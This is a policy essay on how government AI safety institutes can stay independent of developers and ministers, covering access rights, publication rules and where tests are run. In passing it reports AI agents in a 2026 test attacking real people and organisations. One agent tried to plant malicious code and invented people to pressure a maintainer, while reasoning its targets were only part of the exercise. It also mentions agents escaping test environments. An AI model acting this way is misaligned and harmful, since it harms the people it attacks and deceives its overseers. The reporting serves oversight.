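| Staff rules | Officials no longer count 1 against publishing because they hope to work for the developer | 0.2 | 0.3 |
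| Distance from ministers | Ministers who want the developer's investment can no longer impose a cost of 2 for publishing | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Outside oversight or foreign peer review | Reviewers discover the unpublished report, and the institute's reputation suffers by 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pooled testing | Partner institutes share results for half the models, so the institute loses 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The sizes of these effects are arbitrary, but the table shows that some safeguards fail in particular circumstances. For example, pooled testing helps only if the partners keep their own access. British testers could not have got results for Mythos 5.1 from partners in Japan or Canada, because Anthropic had excluded every organisation outside the United States.

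An institute can also reduce what it would lose by being cut off if it does more work that needs no developer's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build up British firms that test AI, and to research ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. If staff could do work worth 4 during a year without access, the institute would lose only 6, and it should publish whenever p was below 0.5.

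### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that an unpublished report has no value. But if a private warning to the developer already achieves 2 of the report's 3 units of value, publishing adds only 1, and the institute should publish only if p is below 0.1. The case for publishing any single report therefore weakens as private cooperation improves, but if officials reason this way every time, the public will learn very little.

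However, the example leaves out the damage that silence can do to an institute's credibility. People who learn that an institute withholds bad news will stop believing its good news, so its later tests will be less useful. An institute that took this into account would publish at higher values of p.

The institute could also lose access for reasons unrelated to its reports, as AISI probably did in 2026. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a foreign government will block access next year whatever the institute publishes, the expected value of its testing is only 6 even if it stays silent. It then has less to protect and should publish if p is below 0.5. Political uncertainty could therefore make a sensible institute more willing to publish, though nervous officials might well become more cautious.

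Developers can also make access less useful without cutting it off. A company might supply a model a week later than usual, answer questions slowly or keep some of the safeguards on. Each of these would hurt the institute less than losing a full year's access, but the company could do them more often and deny that they were connected to a report.

Finally, the example treats p as fixed, but a developer has reasons not to withdraw. It would lose expert testing and might look as if it had something to hide. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Andy Burnham at Prime Minister's Questions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Few companies would want that attention, so the prospect of it should lower p. But it deters a developer only if the refusal becomes public, and the British government's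 reluctance to say which models AISI receives makes it easier to refuse quietly.

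## Would a legal right of access make an institute more independent?

A statutory access right could make it illegal for a developer to withhold a model from AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would also give an institute less reason to be lenient, because a developer that disliked one report would still have to give access to its next model. How much protection the right gives depends on its wording. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act are a working example.

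### What an access right has to specify

The law first has to define which models it covers. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that developers place on the EU market, wherever those developers are based, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That threshold is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do would need updating less often, but an institute might have to test a model before it knew whether the law gave it access. The EU partly avoids this problem by letting the European Commission designate models below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk.

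Testing is most useful before release, when a developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. The AI Act is weak at this stage because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market. The Commission might therefore struggle to demand access to an unreleased one. A model that a developer never offered in Europe could fall outside the Act altogether.

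A right must also specify how deep the access goes, or a developer could satisfy it by giving testers the same interface its customers use. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards and the records of the developer's own tests. To study the model's internal workings or retrain it, they also need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can request access to the model through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Neither article mentions weights or a version without safeguards. The wording probably covers both, but a developer could dispute that while the model was already on sale.

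With deeper access, a careless institute can do more damage. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model and strip out its safeguards, so a law might let testers examine the weights only on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Such duties also help the institute, because a developer then has less reason to cite security when refusing access.

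A request under the AI Act must set a deadline, but the Act does not specify how long it should be. AISI's quick findings on Mythos would have been much less useful as a warning if they had been delayed by a month-long dispute over access. A law could instead set minimum terms, such as access three weeks before release and answers to written questions within two working days.

For refusing access or information, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 extends the same penalty to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which is important because testers often cannot check what a developer tells them. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. But regulators do not catch or fine every offender. If refusing is worth G to a developer, and it faces a probability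 q of a fine F, a developer that cared only about money would comply only if

qF ≥ G.

A developer facing a 25% chance of a €600 million fine would refuse access whenever refusal was worth more than €150 million to it. The launch of a leading model could easily be worth more than that. Article 93 gives the Commission a stronger threat by letting it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

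Developers need a way to contest unreasonable demands. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, and under the EU treaties an appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. If it did, a developer could put off complying by appealing until the release date had passed.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these provisions only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how developers respond. The Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A developer is therefore likely to see an evaluation as the start of a case against it, and officials may hesitate to begin an evaluation.

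### Britain's power to investigate incidents

Britain has moved towards a much narrower power. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that consultation and further regulations would follow.

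Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. On her reading, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith opposes the clause, and Miller has an interest in stricter rules because his company monitors AI agents. They could both be partly right if the power is broad but ministers can use it only after an incident. Ministers did little to resolve this. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would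 cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

On either reading, the clause does not seem to entitle AISI to test each new model before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published a month after the amendment, still lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework. In early December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and he would hardly need to ask if the law already required it. The Lords had added the clause to the bill and MPs have debated it, but ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming" in early December.

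The committee wants much more, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. It proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, and a regulator separate from AISI would enforce the rules. The committee also wants safeguards to apply during development, which would close the gap in the EU's timing. It had reason to worry about development, because in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments and got into government systems.

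"Meaningful access" is still vague enough for a developer to claim that a customer interface and a few documents satisfy it, so someone would have to define it. In September 2024, when a British AI bill seemed likely, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed leaving most technical details, including model access, to expert authorities because AI and the methods for testing it change quickly. That is sensible for the choice of tests, since any that Parliament wrote into law would soon be out of date. But each decision left to later regulations gives developers another chance to narrow the right, in consultations that few outsiders follow. Parliament could write the basic entitlements into the law, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards and a minimum testing period, and let the institute decide how to use them.

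### Australia's evaluators inside the company

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for independent evaluation. On the same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties for companies that want to operate in Australia, including security controls, rapid notice of incidents and allowing others to evaluate their models. A new regulator would enforce the duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government did not publish a draft bill, say which companies the duties would cover or give a start date. It also did not explain how evaluators would get enough access without exposing companies' secrets.

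A parliamentary committee was more specific about access in its final report later that month. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee envisages evaluators embedded in developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. An embedded evaluator might hear about a worrying test result from staff, whereas an outsider with a right to request documents has to know a document exists before asking for it. But an evaluator who spends every day with the developer's staff may also come to share their view of which results are worrying, a danger familiar from bank examination.

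Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, instead of repeating the same tests for every country. However, AISI and CAISI have only voluntary access, so an Australian legal duty might rely on agreements that developers can withdraw from. The duty could also strengthen AISI's position, because a developer that needed an AISI evaluation to operate in Australia would have more to lose by denying AISI access.

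The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | British amendment | Commons committee's plan | Australian proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models on the EU market | Models that essential services rely on, as Smith reads it | Designated high-risk systems | "Frontier AI", with no threshold yet |
| Stage | Mainly after release | After an incident, as Miller reads it | During development, before release and after major changes | Development and release, with details of evaluation unsettled |
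| Depth of access | Documents, an interface and source code | Information, and possibly inspections and tests | "Meaningful access" | "Employee-like access", proposed by the parliamentary committee |
| Consequence of refusal | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sanctions | A regulator could delay or prohibit deployment | "Significant penalties", with no amount yet |
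| Status | In force | Not yet law | Recommendation | Government plan and committee recommendation |

### Would developers stay away?

A developer can avoid a national law by keeping its product out of the country. Smith argues that Britain can't risk losing access to American models, because it has no general-purpose developer of its own and needs those models to find security flaws before attackers do. Government figures support her on this point. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. A government that relies on these models for its defence will be reluctant to fine the companies that supply them.

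Smith also cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, that compared the availability of AI models in Europe and the United States. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no statutory access right, so such a right cannot explain any of its 7 per cent. The EU's figure was four percentage points higher, but the AI Act is only one possible reason for the difference. EU competition law is another. The percentages also don't show how long users waited, and a week's delay harms them much less than a permanent refusal.

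The figures therefore give little support to the claim that an access right would drive developers away, but they do not refute it, because the EU's enforcement powers are very new and a strict pre-release right would require more of developers than the AI Act does. The threat to leave is more believable in a small market. A developer might give up its Australian customers to avoid a burdensome inspection, but giving up its EU customers would cost far more.

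A refusal can also come from the developer's own government, and a national right of access offers the least protection in that case. If Britain had demanded Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a British law after the American order of June 2026, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a right that covered only models on the British market would not have applied to it. Britain could write a broader right, but it would have little to threaten a company with over a product not sold there.

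### Would cooperation shrink to the legal minimum?

Developers now give institutes things that a law can't easily specify, such as an engineer's explanation of a strange result. A company that resents compulsory testing might provide only what the law requires. The value of a legal right would then depend on how much access it guarantees when a company is unwilling to help.

In the earlier example, a right of access meant that the institute should publish if the probability of retaliation was below 0.75, rather than 0.3. But that assumed a resentful developer would still have to supply access worth 6 out of 10. If the legal minimum is worth only 2, the institute loses 8 when a developer retaliates, and the limit falls to 0.375, only slightly higher than with no right at all. A vaguely worded right could therefore leave an institute almost as dependent on developers as before.

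Extending "limited-use protections", as Australia's committee proposes, would preserve some candour. Regulators would be barred from using certain information about possible unauthorised activity to penalise the company that had to provide it, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. A similar rule for test results would let a developer show testers a dangerous flaw without giving regulators evidence they could use to fine the company. The rule would need limits, or a developer could avoid punishment by disclosing everything just before an inspection.

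Even complete access is of little use to an institute whose staff lack the expertise to interpret what they receive. A developer could comply with the law by sending thousands of pages of training records that nobody at the institute understands. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats skills as a precondition for managing AI safety. AISI could probably use a broad right of access immediately, but a new institute might first have to hire experts, or borrow them as the AI Act allows the Commission to do. If a government passed an access law but cut the institute's budget, the institute could well end up weaker than it was under voluntary access.

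### What American bank examiners can demand

Since the 1860s, American bank examiners have had the kind of access that AI testers lack. Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Regulators can also examine outside companies that do work for a bank, much as if the bank had done the work itself. An AI law could give testers similar access to the cloud companies that run developers' models. A bank that gives its regulator a confidential legal document can still withhold it from everyone else, so it can't cite the risk of exposure in court as a reason to refuse.

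A fixed examination schedule may do as much for examiners' independence as these powers. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Officials therefore don't have to single out a bank, and an examination doesn't imply suspicion. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has to choose which models to evaluate and justify each choice. If a law required an institute to test every new model above a certain threshold, developers would have less reason to resent a test as a sign of suspicion, and a minister would find it harder to spare a favoured company. Such a requirement is one of the few features of an access right that helps against political control as well as developer capture.

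The same right of access would be less effective in an AI law than in banking law. Banks need a charter to operate, most also need deposit insurance, and the authorities can take both away. A developer needs no licence to build or release a model in Britain or the United States.

Examiners' powers also failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reported in its own review the following month that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower its rating for that risk when it failed. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to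 reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching conclusions. The examiners had enough access to see the problem and the power to make the bank fix it, but they acted too slowly.

An AI safety institute would be in a weaker position, because it could obtain equally good information and still have no power to act on it. A right of access would need to come with a duty to respond. For example, the law could require a minister or regulator to answer any serious finding in writing before the model's release. They might still do nothing, but they would have to give reasons.

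## Who should decide what an institute publishes?

An institute needs the right to publish its findings without the consent of developers or ministers. A minister who has to answer a finding in writing can still answer it poorly, and voters will notice only if they can read the finding. No law gives AISI or CAISI such a right, and the agreements that might give them part of it are secret.

### Developers' rights to review reports

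Neither government has published the full terms on which developers supply models for testing, so outsiders don't know whether a developer may see a draft, how long it has to comment, or whether it can veto a passage. White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May 2026 agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times.

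Journalists have learned more about developers' contracts with private evaluators. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a term matters most when the two sides disagree about what is confidential. A person familiar with past dealings said that what developers regard as intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

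Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators in September. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, the companies were still seeking strict control over publication, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

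A government can probably negotiate better terms than a private firm can. But a developer might ask to approve the first reports of a new institute in a small country, much as Anthropic does with a new evaluator.

Whatever the terms are, they have not kept every weakness secret. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, which tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that testers who tried to get around the model's safeguards obtained "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic welcomed the exercise, but it had little to lose, since the institutes added that the result was consistent with earlier research on AI systems.

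### The order that stopped CAISI publishing

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. No agreement with a developer could have prevented this. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

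According to Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the executive order also sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the agency's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

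There is no public evidence that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve CAISI's power. Budd also pointed out that CAISI had publicly reported security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so the halt deprived American companies of official criticism of a competitor. But if officials can choose which reports to publish, they could later resume publication for Chinese models alone, which would benefit American developers.

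Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through a private partner. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute, and its own results for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible dangerous use. Meta, an AI developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. A company partly owned by a developer could therefore publish results from a government partnership while the government's own testers did not publish their assessments.

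Freedom of information law has been a poor substitute for publication. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for records of the government's secret framework for evaluating frontier models and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

### AISI's report on Mythos 5

Two months after the order to CAISI, AISI published an embarrassing account of two developers' models and named both developers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cyber test in July in which it ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious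 code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. This is a weak basis for ranking the two, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI warned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It also admitted that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was safe.

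AISI could hardly have kept this incident quiet, because the agent had left traces on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove them and warn the users involved. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents of their own. AISI did not say in its announcement whether either company had commented on a draft.

AISI's later study is better evidence of independence, because AISI could easily have chosen not to do it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. AISI published the study on 23 October, eleven days after Narayan announced that it was testing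 new models again, when it had good reason to avoid annoying developers.

The same day, Anthropic published an analysis that AISI (2026) described as independent of AISI's own. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported its main result: when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic released this figure about its own product, so it was not trying to hide the finding. Voluntary access therefore doesn't always prevent criticism, but AISI has yet to publish something that a developer fought to keep secret. It also has no more legal protection than CAISI if a minister tells it to stop publishing.

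### A model publication clause

A contract can stop a developer from vetoing a report, but it cannot stop ministers from giving orders to their own department. Protection against both has to come from a statute, which could contain terms like these:

1. The institute's director decides what it publishes. No minister or developer may block, delay or change a report except under the terms below, and any agreement that requires a developer's consent has no effect.
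2. Within ten working days of finishing its tests, the institute sends a draft to the developer and the minister. They have ten working days to point out factual errors, and the institute publishes their comments alongside its report.
3. Either may ask the director to remove a passage that would materially help someone to cause serious harm, reveal test questions the institute means to reuse, or disclose personal or properly classified information. The developer may also ask the director to remove trade secrets and information that it volunteered, unless readers need them to understand a serious risk. Each request must identify the passage and give reasons.
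4. If the director refuses, the developer or minister has three working days to appeal to an outside referee, whom neither can appoint alone or dismiss. The referee has ten working days to decide.
5. The institute publishes no later than 35 working days after testing ends, and sends the legislature a copy the same day. If the developer has not released the model, the institute may wait for the release, but for no more than six months.
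6. Each report notes how many passages the institute withheld, on what grounds, at whose request, and when it will reconsider them.

The steps before publication take at most 33 working days, which leaves two for preparing the final text. The director should be able to shorten the timetable in an emergency.

When the referee has not ruled by the time a report is due, the institute should withhold any disputed passage that might help someone make a weapon until the referee rules, and publish the rest. If the dispute is over a trade secret, the institute should publish the passage. The developer may lose money if the referee later rules in its favor, but if the institute withheld these passages too, every developer would gain from dragging out its appeals.

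Flaws that attackers could exploit need more time before publication. Google's security researchers normally give other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details, and an institute could do the same while disclosing at once that a serious flaw exists. The exception should be narrow, because otherwise a developer could describe almost any bad result as a vulnerability that it was still fixing. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a private evaluator, promises developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, but limits that category to reproducible flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and have a feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

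Withholding is hardest to police when the reason given is that the information is classified. Under the 2026 executive order, an American government could classify a whole assessment and leave the director with nothing to publish. Requiring reasons for withholding each passage would help, but presidents claim constitutional authority over classified information, so Congress might struggle to give a referee the final decision. Congress could at least ensure that some of its members receive the full report.

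### When a sponsor or a minister objects

The clause's ban on requiring a developer's consent addresses a problem medical researchers know well. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug in the United States, with cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer, which Boots later bought, paid for the study under a contract that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. Dong finished in 1990 and found that the drugs were equivalent.

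Boots spent the next few years attacking the study. University investigators examined its complaints and found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's study, but in January 1995 Boots threatened to sue, the university declined to defend her, and she withdrew the paper shortly before publication. A Boots employee then published a reanalysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion. Her own paper appeared in April 1997, after press coverage and pressure from the Food and Drug Administration. It estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year.

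A ten-day comment period and a deadline for publication would have saved Dong most of those seven years. The university's investigators did much of what a referee would do, but they had no power to get the paper published. The university also refused to defend her. A researcher who expects to face a company's lawyers alone may give in even if the law is on her side, so the clause should also require the government to defend staff who publish under it.

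The closest British precedent for protection against ministers is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the OBR "complete discretion" in performing its duties and a right to the government information it needs. The Treasury sees drafts of the OBR's forecasts but cannot rewrite them.

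In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, still avoided an unwelcome forecast by announcing about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the OBR for one, although it had offered to produce it. He could do this because the chancellor controlled the timing of the OBR's forecasts, though not their contents. Parliament partly fixed this in 2024 by requiring the OBR to report on major tax and spending measures even if the Treasury doesn't ask. The model clause avoids the same weakness by counting its time limit from the end of testing, which a minister can't postpone simply by failing to act on a draft. A minister could still tell the institute not to test a model at all.

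A legal duty to publish also needs someone to enforce it. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it moved them, including material that had been public for years, behind a login for holders of Defense Department access cards, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two Democratic members of Congress objected, which they could do partly because Congress had also received the reports. The model clause sends the legislature its own copy for this reason. Parliament or Congress could also let outsiders go to court if the institute missed its deadline.

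### Nuclear openness and bank secrecy

Regulators of nuclear plants and banks have made opposite choices about publication. Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published regular assessments of each reactor and graded inspection findings by colour, from green (least serious) to red (most serious). The plant's owner can respond before the NRC settles on a serious grade. A company that wants the NRC to withhold a trade secret must identify the information and swear to its reasons, and the NRC decides. The NRC keeps the details of security inspections secret. These rules are close to the model clause, but they lack its outside referee and deadline.

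American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and the law forbids the bank to disclose its rating. The Federal Reserve disclosed in its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank that, in the summer of 2022, supervisors had marked the bank's management down to "fair" and judged its parent company's governance deficient, which restricted the company's growth. Depositors and shareholders could see from the bank's accounts that its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, but they knew nothing of these judgments or of the supervisors' 31 unresolved findings.

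Publishing the ratings might have made the bank act sooner, or it might have brought the collapse forward. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Panicked withdrawals can ruin even a sound bank, which is a serious reason to keep bank ratings secret. That reason is much weaker for AI models. If customers abandon a model after a bad report, the developer loses revenue, but the model doesn't become more dangerous. A vague or exaggerated report could still cause needless alarm, which an institute can counter by publishing the number of tests and the caveats, as AISI did in August.

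The risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy. A report can show attackers which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. Even harmless test questions can lose their value if they are published, because a developer can train its next model on them. Scale kept DualChem's data private for that reason. But an institute can omit these details and still publish its conclusion. Pentagon officials argued more broadly that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from many separate reports. That danger may be real, but the argument would justify withholding almost anything. Removing old reports also does little about copies adversaries have already made.

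The argument about candour is the hardest of the three to settle. Developers may tell an institute less if they expect it to publish what they say. The NRC still learns a great deal about the plants it writes about, but it can demand information and close a plant, so its experience may not apply to an institute that relies on goodwill. The American nuclear industry keeps its own peer reviews of plants confidential to encourage frankness. The model clause draws on both arrangements. It lets the institute publish what it discovers but protects most of what a developer volunteers. A developer could try to exploit this protection by volunteering a flaw just before testers would have found it, then claiming confidentiality for the whole subject. The institute should therefore be free to publish anything its own tests establish, even if the developer disclosed it first.

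Publishing findings can also make testers more timid. A tester who knows that a harsh sentence will reach the newspapers may soften it before any developer or minister sees it. Publication does not guarantee accuracy either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not warned the public in its published assessments because its inspectors had missed the problem too.

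## Does it matter whose computers the tests run on?

Whoever runs the computers may be able to watch an institute's tests, limit them or change the model being tested, and the institute can publish only what its tests find. Public compute removes much of that influence if the institute also has a copy of the model's weights, but it helps much less if the institute doesn't.

### Three places to run a model

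| | On the developer's servers | On a commercial cloud | On public compute, with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the tests | The developer | The cloud company has the technical means, and sometimes the developer does too | The institute and the public body that runs the machine |
| Who can limit or stop them | The developer | The cloud company, and the developer if the model is closed | The machine's operator, or ministers |
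| Who can change the model | The developer | The developer or cloud company if the model is closed, otherwise the institute | The institute |

If the tests run on a developer's servers, the developer can record every question a tester sends. It may promise not to, but the institute would struggle to check whether it kept that promise. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and the institute's scores would then overstate how safe or capable that model was.

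Testers can withhold some questions from the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a set of hard mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that access helped. However, OpenAI's servers still received the withheld questions whenever Epoch tested an OpenAI model.

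A developer could also give the institute's account a more cautious model than its customers get. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this to AISI or CAISI, but it would be hard to detect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models. In 11 cases, the pattern of answers differed from what Meta's released weights produced. Some of those differences may have been harmless results of attempts to save money. The researchers could find them only because they had the original weights, which an institute testing a closed model normally lacks.

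On a commercial cloud, an institute can rent machines and load a model it has downloaded, or it can pay to use a closed model that the cloud company hosts. The second option may hide the tests from the developer. Amazon, for example, has told users of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that the models' developers cannot see their prompts. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and an institute that tested Anthropic's models on Bedrock would have to trust Amazon to keep its prompts from Anthropic.

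If the weights are on a public machine, the institute can check that nobody has altered them. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file. If even one number in the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change.

### What public compute can do without the weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Even if a government built the world's largest supercomputer, its testers would have to send their questions to machines that these companies or their cloud partners run.

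In the earlier example, the institute should publish a critical report if the chance of retaliation is below a certain limit. Being able to run three of the ten models on public machines raised that limit from 0.3 to 0.43. If all ten models were closed, it would fall back to 0.3. If seven could run on public machines, the institute would lose no more from retaliation than the report was worth, so it should publish unless retaliation was certain.

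Closed models are kept off public machines for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer, has about 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit on eleven chips, although the institute would need more to run many tests at once.

The main obstacle to an institute hosting a model's weights is getting the developer's permission. The developer has good reason to worry about theft, and it may also have to hand over secret software that makes the model run efficiently. Some chips can isolate a model so that the machine's owner can use it but not copy it, and the developer cannot see the owner's questions. But researchers with physical access to such machines, which the institute would also have, have broken several of these protections.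 A legal right to the weights would let the institute obtain them even if the developer refused, but the institute would still have to secure its facility.

Public compute is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models. An institute can remove such a model's safeguards, study its internal workings and repeat a test as often as its budget allows. It still needs the developer's cooperation to do any of this before release, when testing matters most because nobody can recall downloaded copies afterwards.

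Public machines also help with analysing test results. AI agents produce long records of what they did, and testers often use another model to analyse them. If that model runs on a developer's servers, the developer receives the records, which may concern its own product or a rival's. Testers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on a public machine.

An institute could also build imitations of the internet on its own machines for agents to work in. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics test in which agents had an offline library of 476,000 research papers and no network access. Similar precautions might have prevented AISI's accident in July 2026, when agents with open internet access attacked real people and organisations.

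### Cloud companies with stakes in developers

The three largest cloud companies all have a financial interest in at least one developer. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27 per cent of it after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By November 2024 Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had committed to invest $8 billion in it, though it had not yet paid the full amount. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, and later agreed to supply it with up to a million chips. These shareholdings change as the developers raise more money.

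Cloud companies with no stake in the developer being tested are becoming harder to find. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, which CAISI has agreed to test.

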